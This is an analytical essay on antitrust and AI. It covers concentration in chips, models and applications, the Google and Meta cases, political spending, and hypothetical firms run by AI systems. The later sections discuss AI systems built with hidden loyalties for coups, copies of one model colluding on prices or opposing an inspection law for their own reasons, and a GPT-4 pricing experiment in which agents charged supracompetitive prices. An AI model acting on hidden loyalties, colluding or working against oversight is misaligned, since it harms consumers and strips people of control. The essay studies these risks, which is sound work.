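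Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud revenue, and it has become more concentrated while cloud revenue has become less so. Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The cloud figures include ordinary business computing, such as payroll databases, and leave out capacity that companies keep for their own use. The ownership figure is therefore a better measure of who can train the most powerful AI systems, but antitrust agencies usually measure sales.

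### Frontier models

The two estimates of concentration among models differ widely because they measure different things. Du's index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. These data probably understate concentration because they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and cover customers who chose a service built for switching between suppliers.

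The difference between Du's and Akimitsu's figures could decide a merger case. If two developers with 8 percent of the market each merged, the index would rise by 2 × 8 × 8, or 128 points. The agencies would presume harm if they started from Du's figure, but not if they started from Akimitsu's. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" by using a threshold that the agencies abandoned in 2023.

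One reason to expect few firms in this market is that training a model is expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. Suppose a model costs $400 million to train and $0.50 to run for each million tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure use. If one developer sells a billion units of a million tokens each, its average cost is $0.90 per unit. If four developers each train a model and split the same sales equally, the average cost is $2.10. Narechania and Sitaraman say machine learning has characteristics of a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

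*Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, finds economies of scale in computing power, data and talent. It also finds economies of scope, because a developer can spread the costs of one model across many markets, such as coding, translation and customer service. Korinek and Vipra worry that an early lead could give one company the whole market, and that firms that own both models and the inputs to them could shut out rivals. Yet they describe current competition as fierce, and their forecast of concentration is conditional.

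So far, the forecast has not come true. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from zero to 13 percent of the market Du studied in 18 months. Du puts the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.4 million, against $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This comparison overstates the gap because the lower figure omits earlier research and failed experiments, but even a much smaller gap would weaken the case for natural monopoly. DeepSeek then offered its R1 reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's high price reflected market power. That is plausible, though DeepSeek could also have had lower costs or accepted a loss to win customers.

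DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Chinese models with open weights accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. If that gap persists, a developer could charge monopoly prices only for capabilities its models had gained in the past year or so. Open models would limit prices in the same way as the AI-run firm's old rivals, who would return if its price rose above $20. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models an imperfect substitute for competition, partly because anyone running one still needs chips and a data center.

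The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run standard science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of reaching the same score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute most of this to better algorithms, which cut the price by about a factor of 3 per year. Competition seems to have contributed too, since prices fell somewhat faster for closed models, whose sellers have profit margins to cut, than for open ones.

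The price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because newer models are larger and generate many more tokens as they reason. Du likewise finds no steady fall in the price per token of flagship models. His result is partly an artifact of sorting models into tiers partly by price, since a flagship model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its tier. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues does not have this problem.

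A court applying the consumer welfare standard would adjust prices for quality and probably conclude that buyers are much better off. That conclusion holds for a company that wants to sort its email. But a bank whose competitors all use the newest model to find flaws in one another's trading strategies has less choice, because last year's model is of little use to it however cheap it becomes. In a contest for power, as in the bank's case, the advantage comes from having the best model. Open models compete least with the best models, whose prices have risen most.

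### Applications

Applications look the most competitive under either test. A small team can build one by paying for access to a model, and buyers have many applications to choose from. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. The basic subscription had cost $20 a month since early 2023, while the models behind it had become much better. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app at about the same time, so even the most popular application has a rival with a comparable audience.

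However, many of these businesses depend on a supplier that also competes with them. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude models from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, with less than a week's notice by Windsurf's account. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and Windsurf could still offer its users other companies' models. A Brandeisian would notice that a software company had suddenly lost an important input because OpenAI might soon own it. If Claude had been the only good model, the same decision could have put Windsurf out of business.

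### Spending and shared ownership

Takigawa and Radic (2026), in *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*, argue that AI shows why antitrust should not test for size. Developing chips and models involves enormous fixed costs, nobody knows which designs will prove best, and large firms pay for much of the research and infrastructure. They want antitrust agencies to pursue exclusionary conduct and harmful acquisitions instead, and they think rivalry with China strengthens their case. The rivalry does strengthen the case for scale, but it also gives large firms a powerful argument against any regulation, since a government that regards them as a strategic asset will hesitate to weaken them.

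In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annual revenue was running at about $20 billion. Khan's argument about Amazon applies much better here than it did to the AI-run firm, because patient investors let OpenAI sell at a loss. A predatory-pricing suit would still probably fail. The usual measure of cost includes the electricity and computing needed to answer a customer's question, and the fee may well cover that. The losses come largely from training the next model, which that measure leaves out.

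Suppliers and customers have also bought stakes in one another. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few weeks later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity. Microsoft therefore gains when either of these two leading rivals does well.

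The standard HHI ignores such stakes, because each company's sales still count as its own. Economists have a modified index that includes them. If a firm with share a buys a fraction β of a rival with share b and gets no control over it, the modified index rises by

β × a × b

compared with 2ab for a full merger. In early 2025, Google, which makes its own models, owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. If each had 15 percent of the model market, the stake would add 0.14 × 15 × 15, or about 32 points, while a merger would add 450. The agencies presume harm only above 100 points. The smaller number is reasonable as a forecast of prices, since a passive investor in a rival has only a weak reason to compete less. It says little about politics. Two companies that share profits also share an interest in whatever law would raise them, and no merger has to occur first.

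Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if investment collapses, dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened after railroad busts. Merger law might not stop them. Courts can allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company for sale is failing and has no less harmful buyer, and in a bust many companies would qualify. Enforcers who relied on the favorable figures of 2026 would then see a competitive market become concentrated through a series of rescues, each lawful and arguably good for customers.

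### Google and the arrival of generative AI

The Google search case shows how AI can affect an antitrust remedy. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google, with about 90 percent of general searches, had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. The payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. People search for free, but advertisers pay, and Mehta found that Google could raise the price of text ads without worrying about its rivals. American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age* had praised the Justice Department for building the case on consumer welfare, including lost innovation, instead of asking courts to adopt a new theory, and the finding against Google supports that judgment.

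The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to stop it from paying for default placement. On September 2, 2025, he refused both requests, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Companies such as OpenAI had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way that traditional search engines had not for years, so he saw less need for drastic measures. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, to keep Google from using them to dominate generative AI as it had search. He allowed the payments to continue because ending them could badly hurt the companies that received them, and their customers.

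This reasoning about prices, products and entry is careful, but a structuralist would give more weight to the infrastructure on which the new competitors depend. Google owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from it. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis of Apple's own AI models. Google could lose its search monopoly to chatbots and still supply the computing power for several of them. Wheeler and Baer (2025) conclude in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* that competition policy for AI has to look further ahead.

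Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. Google argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states that joined the suit want Google banned from paying to be the default. They say that otherwise Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The states object to what a monopolist can do with its profits, which is close to the structuralist concern, though they confine their objection to buying market position. Both sides asked the court to hear argument as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

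### Meta and a market that moved

In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, for buying Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate them as competitors. It claimed that Meta monopolized "personal social networking", or services people use to keep up with friends and family, and that Snapchat was the main remaining rival. Judge Boasberg ruled against the FTC on November 18, 2025. He held that the FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of trial, regardless of whether it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012 or WhatsApp in 2014, and that the market included TikTok and YouTube.

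He relied on how people use the apps. By 2025, users spent most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers, chosen by recommendation software, much as on TikTok. When Meta's services went down, or when researchers paid people to use them less, many turned to TikTok and YouTube. Meta has stressed the same change on appeal. According to its brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), posts from friends make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the suit.

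The first Trump administration's FTC filed the case, and the dispute was over an ordinary question of market definition, though people often describe the outcome as a defeat for the neo-Brandeisians. For AI, the delay matters more. Nearly five years passed between the complaint and the judgment, and by then the market no longer fit the complaint's description. According to Du's figures, OpenAI lost almost half its market share in three years. A monopolization suit against an AI developer could easily reach judgment after the company had lost its lead, or after it had become too important to restrain.

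Even when the government wins an antitrust case, the company's structure may not change. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, the third in a separate case about Google's advertising software. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Structuralists would find this record damning, but judges would say they are matching the remedy to the violation.

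### Political money on opposite sides

AI companies have entered politics without first becoming monopolists. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta has many interests besides AI, so its total is not fully comparable with the others, but the ranking by spending has little to do with market share in chips or models.

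Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterm elections, through political committees that can raise unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards and state authority to impose them. Meta set aside about $65 million, mainly for state races.

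Laws are a better measure of what this money achieved than election results, because a committee can improve its election record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The legislative record before the midterms was mixed. Much of the industry wanted a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That September, California passed a safety law for frontier developers, which Anthropic supported and industry groups opposed. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the industry some of what it had failed to get from Congress, but it could not repeal state laws.

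Anthropic and the president of OpenAI paid for opposing campaigns, so a merger of the two companies might not increase lobbying as the merger model predicts. Total spending might fall while the merged company's policy went unopposed. Legislators would then hear from fewer well-informed critics, and a researcher who measured only spending would record a decline in corporate influence. A judge would probably block the merger because of its effect on prices, so the consumer welfare standard would protect political competition as a side effect.

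### Dependence as pressure

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how an AI company and its government customer can depend on each other. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which meant the company could lose business with other military contractors.

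Anthropic did not give in. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The military got six months to phase out Claude, a rough measure of how much it relied on the model. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

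The government could risk this fight because it had other suppliers. A year earlier, it was in a weaker position against SpaceX, which now owns xAI. When Trump threatened Elon Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

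Structuralists can fairly take the comparison as support, since having several suppliers protected the government from one of them. But in the Pentagon's case, it also helped the government escape a condition that a supplier had set on the use of force and surveillance. People who fear unaccountable companies will want the state to have alternatives, but anyone worried about an unaccountable state may want at least a few suppliers to be hard to replace, and counting firms can't determine which danger is greater.

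The government could also come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how capable AI would have to become for the United States to fund a transfer to the public worth 11 percent of GDP from AI income. If the government captured about 15 percent of that income, AI would have to be 5 to 7 times as productive at automated tasks as it is today. At 33 percent, about 3.2 times would be enough. Market concentration makes the transfer easier to fund, because firms with market power earn larger profits for the government to tax. Nayebi presents this as a fiscal result, not a reason to want monopolies, but a government that paid its citizens from those profits would have a strong motive to protect the companies that earned them.

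### Who has the most influence?

Nvidia is the strongest case under both tests. It has the largest share of a vital market and very high margins, and it has changed American policy. In April 2025 the government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company said the government had promised to license the sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there too. The government demanded a share of the revenue in both cases, so Nvidia did not get everything it wanted. Nvidia had this access despite a lobbying budget about a fifth the size of Meta's.

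ASML, whose market has the maximum concentration score of 10,000, has by contrast never been allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China, one of the world's largest markets for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has blocked those sales at American urging. Because ASML was the only supplier, governments that wanted to control the technology had only one company to restrain. Its monopoly gives it leverage over chipmakers, but much less over states that can withhold an export license.

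Some of the most active participants in American AI politics would also pass both tests easily. Andreessen Horowitz sells neither chips nor models. SpaceX has 3 percent of the cloud market, yet Musk, whose fortune came mostly from cars and rockets, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, far more than any AI company spent on lobbying. The size of personal fortunes, the government's list of irreplaceable suppliers and the laws that each company stood to gain or lose from would have been better predictors of influence than prices or the HHI.

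## Test cases with firms run by AI systems

Nvidia and SpaceX depend on thousands of engineers, any of whom can resign, leak a document or testify in court. This dependence limits what a powerful company can do, independently of antitrust law. If AI systems did most of a firm's work, the limit would weaken, even if the firm's prices and market shares stayed the same.

### Checks that depend on people

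*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep large institutions roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and without trying, because firms and governments need their work. In the United States, payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies have to pay people, who then decide through their spending what is worth producing. Kulveit and his coauthors think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, though it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen an economy without it.

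Antitrust enforcement relies on insiders who report wrongdoing. In 1992 Mark Whitacre, an executive at the food processor Archer Daniels Midland, told the FBI that his company was fixing the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. He then secretly recorded its meetings with competitors. The company pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine, and several executives went to prison. If AI systems had set the prices, there might have been no meetings to record and no participant who feared prison.

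A secret is also more likely to get out when many employees know it. If 1,000 employees know about a crime and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If 1,000 copies of one AI model do the same work and all respond in the same way, the chance that any of them reports it is still 0.5 percent. Real employees aren't fully independent, since they share a boss and a company culture, but they are far more independent than copies.

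An AI model could also be more willing to refuse than a frightened employee. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the *California Law Review*, describes this encouragement of conscientious objection as the document's most striking feature. If the training works, every copy refuses, which is better protection than a nervous workforce provides. But the company that trains the model can also retrain it, and a firm that dislikes its refusals can buy a more obedient model from someone else. This check on power would therefore depend on a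 few developers rather than the consciences of thousands of people.

### Copies, speed and tax revenue

Each human expert takes years to train, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that anyone with a trained AI system can copy it for the price of the computing power. A firm that has taught a system to manage one warehouse can use copies to manage as many warehouses as it can build. The firm's owners may give up control without wanting to, because if AI systems make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.

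Copying also removes an old limit on the size of firms. Conglomerates have often done badly because a chief executive who understands cement may know little about insurance, whereas copies of one model could be equally competent in both businesses and share everything they learn. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that competition pushes the price of anything easily copied toward zero, so only actors with enough scale or capital to exploit information privately can profit from it. If every merger of such actors makes them more powerful than they were apart, nothing obvious stops them from merging until very few hold most of the wealth, a "capital singularity". This is an extreme extrapolation, and antitrust law would block some of the mergers, but it gives a reason a company might want to be in every market at once.

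A firm could also expand faster than the courts can act. The FTC's case against Meta took nearly five years to reach a judgment. In five years, a firm that started with 2 percent of a market and doubled its share every year would have 64 percent. A judge can order a company to stop a practice before trial, but only if the government shows that it will probably win the case, which is difficult when the firm has 2 percent of the market and its customers like it.

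Governments might have less reason to restrain firms run by AI systems. Kulveit and his coauthors draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they needed their labor, taxes and military service. States that live on oil revenue need their people less and often answer to them less. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax brings in about a tenth. If AI systems replaced most paid work, these proportions could reverse. The government could pay everyone an income from taxes on AI profits, but citizens would then depend on a state that itself depended on a few firms. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions, and its oil companies didn't also supply the government's labor,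 as AI firms might.

### Objections to gradual loss of control

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and power, disputes the conclusion that humanity as a whole would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If the AI systems earned wages, owners could make more copies until those wages fell to subsistence, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. A few rich people would therefore stay in charge unless the AI systems were misaligned. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects a gradual process to leave time for a response.

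His argument about ownership seems largely right, although owning something does not always mean controlling it. Millions of people own shares through pension funds and have no say in what the companies do. But his objection does little to ease the antitrust concern, because a small group of owners whom nobody else can restrain is one version of the danger. Society could also respond in time, as he hopes, only if some institution noticed the problem while a response could still work.

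In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that makes them better. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, form movements and fight back. The expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrived, much as a bank run occurs when customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

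The history of antitrust partly supports Jedlička, since Congress passed the Sherman Act amid public anger at the trusts. But Kulveit and his coauthors do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against it. Strikes are also much less effective if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide would be smooth or inevitable, but not to think that those who resisted it would win.

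Davidson himself worries more about a deliberate seizure of power. Coup leaders have needed many people to cooperate, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways around this need. Leaders could staff the army and government with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the state later buys. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

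A rich company does not automatically control an army. A government can keep people in the chain of command, inspect the systems it buys and use more than one developer. Competition between developers is a real safeguard against sole access, and merger law can help preserve it. It is a much weaker safeguard against hidden loyalties, because a system with one may be sold at a fair price in a competitive market, and its buyers will be satisfied until it acts on that loyalty.

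### Two percent of everything

The first case is an operator that holds 2 percent of every market in a $30 trillion economy. The operator could be a company, a pool of investors or an AI system that manages their money. It adds 4 points (2²) to each market's HHI, and the threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800. It controls $600 billion of output. Walmart's annual sales are somewhat higher, but about three-quarters of that money pays for the goods it sells, whereas the $600 billion counts only the value that the operator's businesses add.

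Under the consumer welfare standard, regulators would have nothing to investigate. Rivals supply the other 98 percent of each market and would replace any output the operator withheld, so the operator cannot raise prices. Its presence may well benefit its customers.

The structuralist merger thresholds do not help either. As with the pool of investors described earlier, the HHI does not rise when the operator enters a market by buying a firm there. The operator could then grow much larger by buying small rivals one at a time. If it held 29 percent of a market and 71 competitors held 1 percent each, the HHI would be only 912. If it did this in every market, the operator would account for $8.7 trillion of output without triggering either numerical presumption in the merger guidelines. The guidelines let the agencies examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, but the agencies would still have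 to find harm to competition in some market.

The political stakes look quite different. If the operator keeps a tenth of its output as profit, it has $60 billion a year, while all reported federal lobbying in 2024 cost about $4.4 billion. Its motives are also unusual, because it would gain little from lobbying for a single industry and much more from changing general business law. If an industry could win a $10 million tax break with a $3 million campaign, the operator's 2 percent share would be worth only $200,000, so it would leave the lobbying to others. But if a change in general business law were worth $100 billion a year to all firms, the operator would gain $2 billion. It could profitably pay for almost any campaign on corporate tax, legal liability for AI systems or the antitrust laws themselves, so Olson's free-rider problem would hardly restrain it.

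Its power to refuse supply is more limited. No customer depends on it, because other firms supply 98 percent of every market. But if it shut everything down at once, national output would fall by 2 percent, about half the drop in the American recession of 2007–2009. Other firms would fill the gap in time, but few governments would want to face an election while output was still down.

To detect this operator, an authority would need to measure aggregate concentration, which is the share of the whole economy's sales or assets that belongs to a few firms, whatever their share of any single market. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) provide the best long-run figures in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. They digitized a century of Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tax statistics that group American corporations by size, and used the number of firms and the combined assets in each group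 to estimate the share held by the largest. The top 0.1 percent of corporations held 47 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 percent by 2018, while the share of the top 1 percent rose from 70 to 97 percent.

Aggregate concentration can rise while the markets where people shop become less concentrated. Imagine 100 equal towns, each with one independent grocery store. A chain enters all of them and takes half the sales in each. The HHI in every town falls from 10,000 to 5,000, and shoppers have a choice for the first time. Nationally, the largest grocer's share rises from 1 to 50 percent. Whether officials notice depends partly on how they count firms. The IRS assigns each whole company to one industry, as Kwon and colleagues explain, while the census splits a company's establishments among their industries. In census figures on market concentration, the operator would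 appear as hundreds of separate firms, each with 2 percent.

The tax figures are still a poor warning of political danger. The top 0.1 percent consists of several thousand companies with different owners and often opposing interests, and some earlier studies of the 20 or so largest American companies found weaker trends. The economists take no position on market power, and they found no long-run rise in profits as a share of sales. The United States also held regular elections throughout the period in which aggregate concentration rose so much, so concentration on this scale is not enough to end democratic control. An authority worried about the operator would instead need to know the largest share of the economy that any one party controls. Squaring that share, as the HHI does, would make a large share look small, because 2 percent of the whole economy adds only 4 points.

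A cap on total size would catch the operator if officials could trace who controls each business. Senator Kennedy's 1979 bill would not have been enough because it covered only mergers.

### Twenty firms, one model

In the second case, 20 companies each sell 5 percent of a country's electricity. Each has a different owner and about $1 billion in revenue. Copies of a single AI model run all of them, setting prices, buying fuel and dealing with regulators. Counting each company separately gives an HHI of 20 × 5², or 500, which is very low. If the copies act as one, the companies amount to a single firm and the HHI is 10,000.

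Intermediate answers are possible too. Let v be the value that each copy places on a dollar of a rival's profit, compared with a dollar of its own firm's. The modified index, the one that takes account of stakes like Google's in Anthropic, is then

500 + 9,500v

because squaring the firms' own shares gives 500 and multiplying the shares of every pair of rivals gives the other 9,500. The earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q with a unit cost of $20, gives the price if the firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

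| v | Modified index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | $23.81 |
| 0.1 | 1,450 | $30.13 |
| 0.5 | 5,250 | $47.54 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $60.00 |

The index passes 1,800 when v is only about 0.14. Many firms that each give a little weight to one another's interests can therefore do as much harm as a large merger.

Economists have debated a similar problem for years, because the same investment funds own shares in most large American companies. Suppose one fund owns 10 percent of each electricity company, a different founder owns 30 percent of each, and thousands of small shareholders own the rest. If managers weigh their shareholders' interests in proportion to their holdings, v is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.1. Without the founders, the formula gives a v of almost 1, since the small shareholders carry almost no weight in it. A 10 percent shareholder seems unlikely to be able to make 20 rivals act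 as one monopoly, so the index is reliable only when its assumption about control is accurate.

The evidence from real companies is also disputed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that common ownership had raised American airfares by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone replied in 2022 that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. An investment fund with shares in competing companies has a clear financial reason to want less competition, but it would have to influence managers who may not listen. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, make the decisions themselves and can predict one another well, but each may have instructions to maximize the profit of a different company.

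Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one decision-maker. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a jury had found that a steel company conspired with its own subsidiary to keep a new competitor out of the market for steel tubing. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict because Section 1 requires an agreement between separate parties, and a parent and such a subsidiary have a single set of interests. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared them to a team of horses with one driver. An agreement between them does not combine power that was previously divided, so only the rules on monopolization can apply.

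In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Court ruled that legal form does not determine whether firms count as a single business. The 32 American football teams had licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which then gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to make caps. The teams argued that they were acting as one business. The Court asked whether the arrangement removed "independent centers of decisionmaking" from the market, and unanimously rejected the teams' argument because each team had its own interest in selling its logo.

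Under these cases, the 20 electricity companies would almost certainly count as 20 separate companies, because they have separate owners who each want their own company to do well. Competitors can likewise hire the same law firm without becoming one business. A plaintiff would then have to prove an agreement. Prices that rise together are not enough, since competitors may lawfully observe and match one another's prices. If a court did treat the copies as one decision-maker, they could not conspire under the *Copperweld* rule. The plaintiff would have to bring a monopolization case and show bad conduct beyond every company choosing the best software.

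A similar problem already exists. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over its use of their confidential data. In 2025 the parties proposed a settlement that would restrict that use. The case fits existing law fairly well because the landlords supplied the data, which are evidence of what they agreed to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, suggests a harder case. In their experiment, pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far their prices rose above the competitive level.

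Copies can behave alike without sharing an aim. Two copies of a chess program will find the same moves in the same position, yet each plays to beat the other. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, because its answer to one is in effect its answer to all, and describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". That phrase describes well how copies respond to the same circumstances. If the price of gas jumps, all 20 electricity companies may cut production by the same amount within seconds, without any understanding between them. This could cause a blackout, but it would not make the copies a cartel.

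Antitrust analysis should treat copies of an AI model that run competing companies as one decision-maker to the extent that each copy gives up its own company's profit to benefit the others. A regulator could test for this by replacing the model at one company with a different developer's model. If the remaining copies competed harder against the new model than they had against another copy, they had been giving up profit for each other. The test would show little if the copies detected it, and regulators would probably have to run it in simulated markets first.

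Political behavior may need to be measured separately. Each copy could compete on price as its owners instructed, so that v was zero and electricity cost $23.81. All 20 could still advise their boards to oppose the same inspection law, and write 20 different submissions against it. The legislature would seem to be hearing from 20 independent companies with no common owner. If the model opposed inspection for reasons of its own, neither the consumer welfare standard nor the HHI would reveal this. A structuralist who looked for bottlenecks would be more likely to notice the risk, because all 20 companies depend on a single developer. Requiring them to use at least three unrelated models would make a common failure or loyalty less likely, though it would not reduce any company's market share.

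### The concrete plant

A small town has one plant that makes ready-mixed concrete, and AI systems schedule its trucks and answer its phone. Concrete starts to set within hours, so builders cannot buy it from far away. The plant sells 30,000 cubic yards a year at $210 a yard, but with competition the price would be $150. Builders overpay by $1.8 million a year, and some houses and barns never get built. The owner has no influence beyond the town, and the local government could bring in concrete at extra cost if it had to.

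Supporters of both schools would notice this plant, whose market has an HHI of 10,000. If the owner created the monopoly by buying the only other plant, both would want to undo the purchase, the consumer welfare supporter because it raised prices and the structuralist because it left one seller. If the market has room for only one plant, the high price is lawful, and a second plant might cost more than it saved. A Brandeisian might then prefer to regulate the price.

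The concrete plant is a false alarm about AI and political power, though. Its annual revenue is only $6.3 million, and its market position would not help anyone escape a court or an election. Enforcement may still be worthwhile to protect the builders. But an agency's lawyers have limited time, and ranking cases by HHI would put the plant far ahead of the operator with $600 billion of output.

### The payment system

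The last case is a company with 60 employees and $40 million in annual revenue. It maintains the AI system that checks and releases a government's pension and salary payments. The government bought the system because it was cheap and caught more fraud than the officials it replaced. Those officials have retired, and a replacement system would take 18 months to build and test.

If the company turned its system off, officials might need a month to restore most payments by hand. At $200 million a day, the losses would reach $6 billion, or 150 times the company's annual revenue. The company could benefit without turning the system off, and perhaps without even threatening to, because a minister who knows what would happen can see for herself that investigating the company's owners would be risky.

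Here the government is the consumer and pays a low price for good service. The company could charge much more, but a large increase would draw attention and give officials a reason to find an alternative. The consumer welfare standard therefore doesn't detect the danger as long as the company wants favors more than money.

The HHI depends on how officials define the market. If the market includes $100 billion of government software, the company has a 0.04 percent share and adds 0.0016 points to the HHI. But the antitrust agencies usually define a market by asking whether a single seller of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5 percent. The government would pay 5 percent more to keep paying pensions, so the market may consist of this one system, with an HHI of 10,000. The standard tools can thus detect that a product has no substitutes. But the company acquired its monopoly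 lawfully and has not bought any other companies, so a court would have no violation to remedy.

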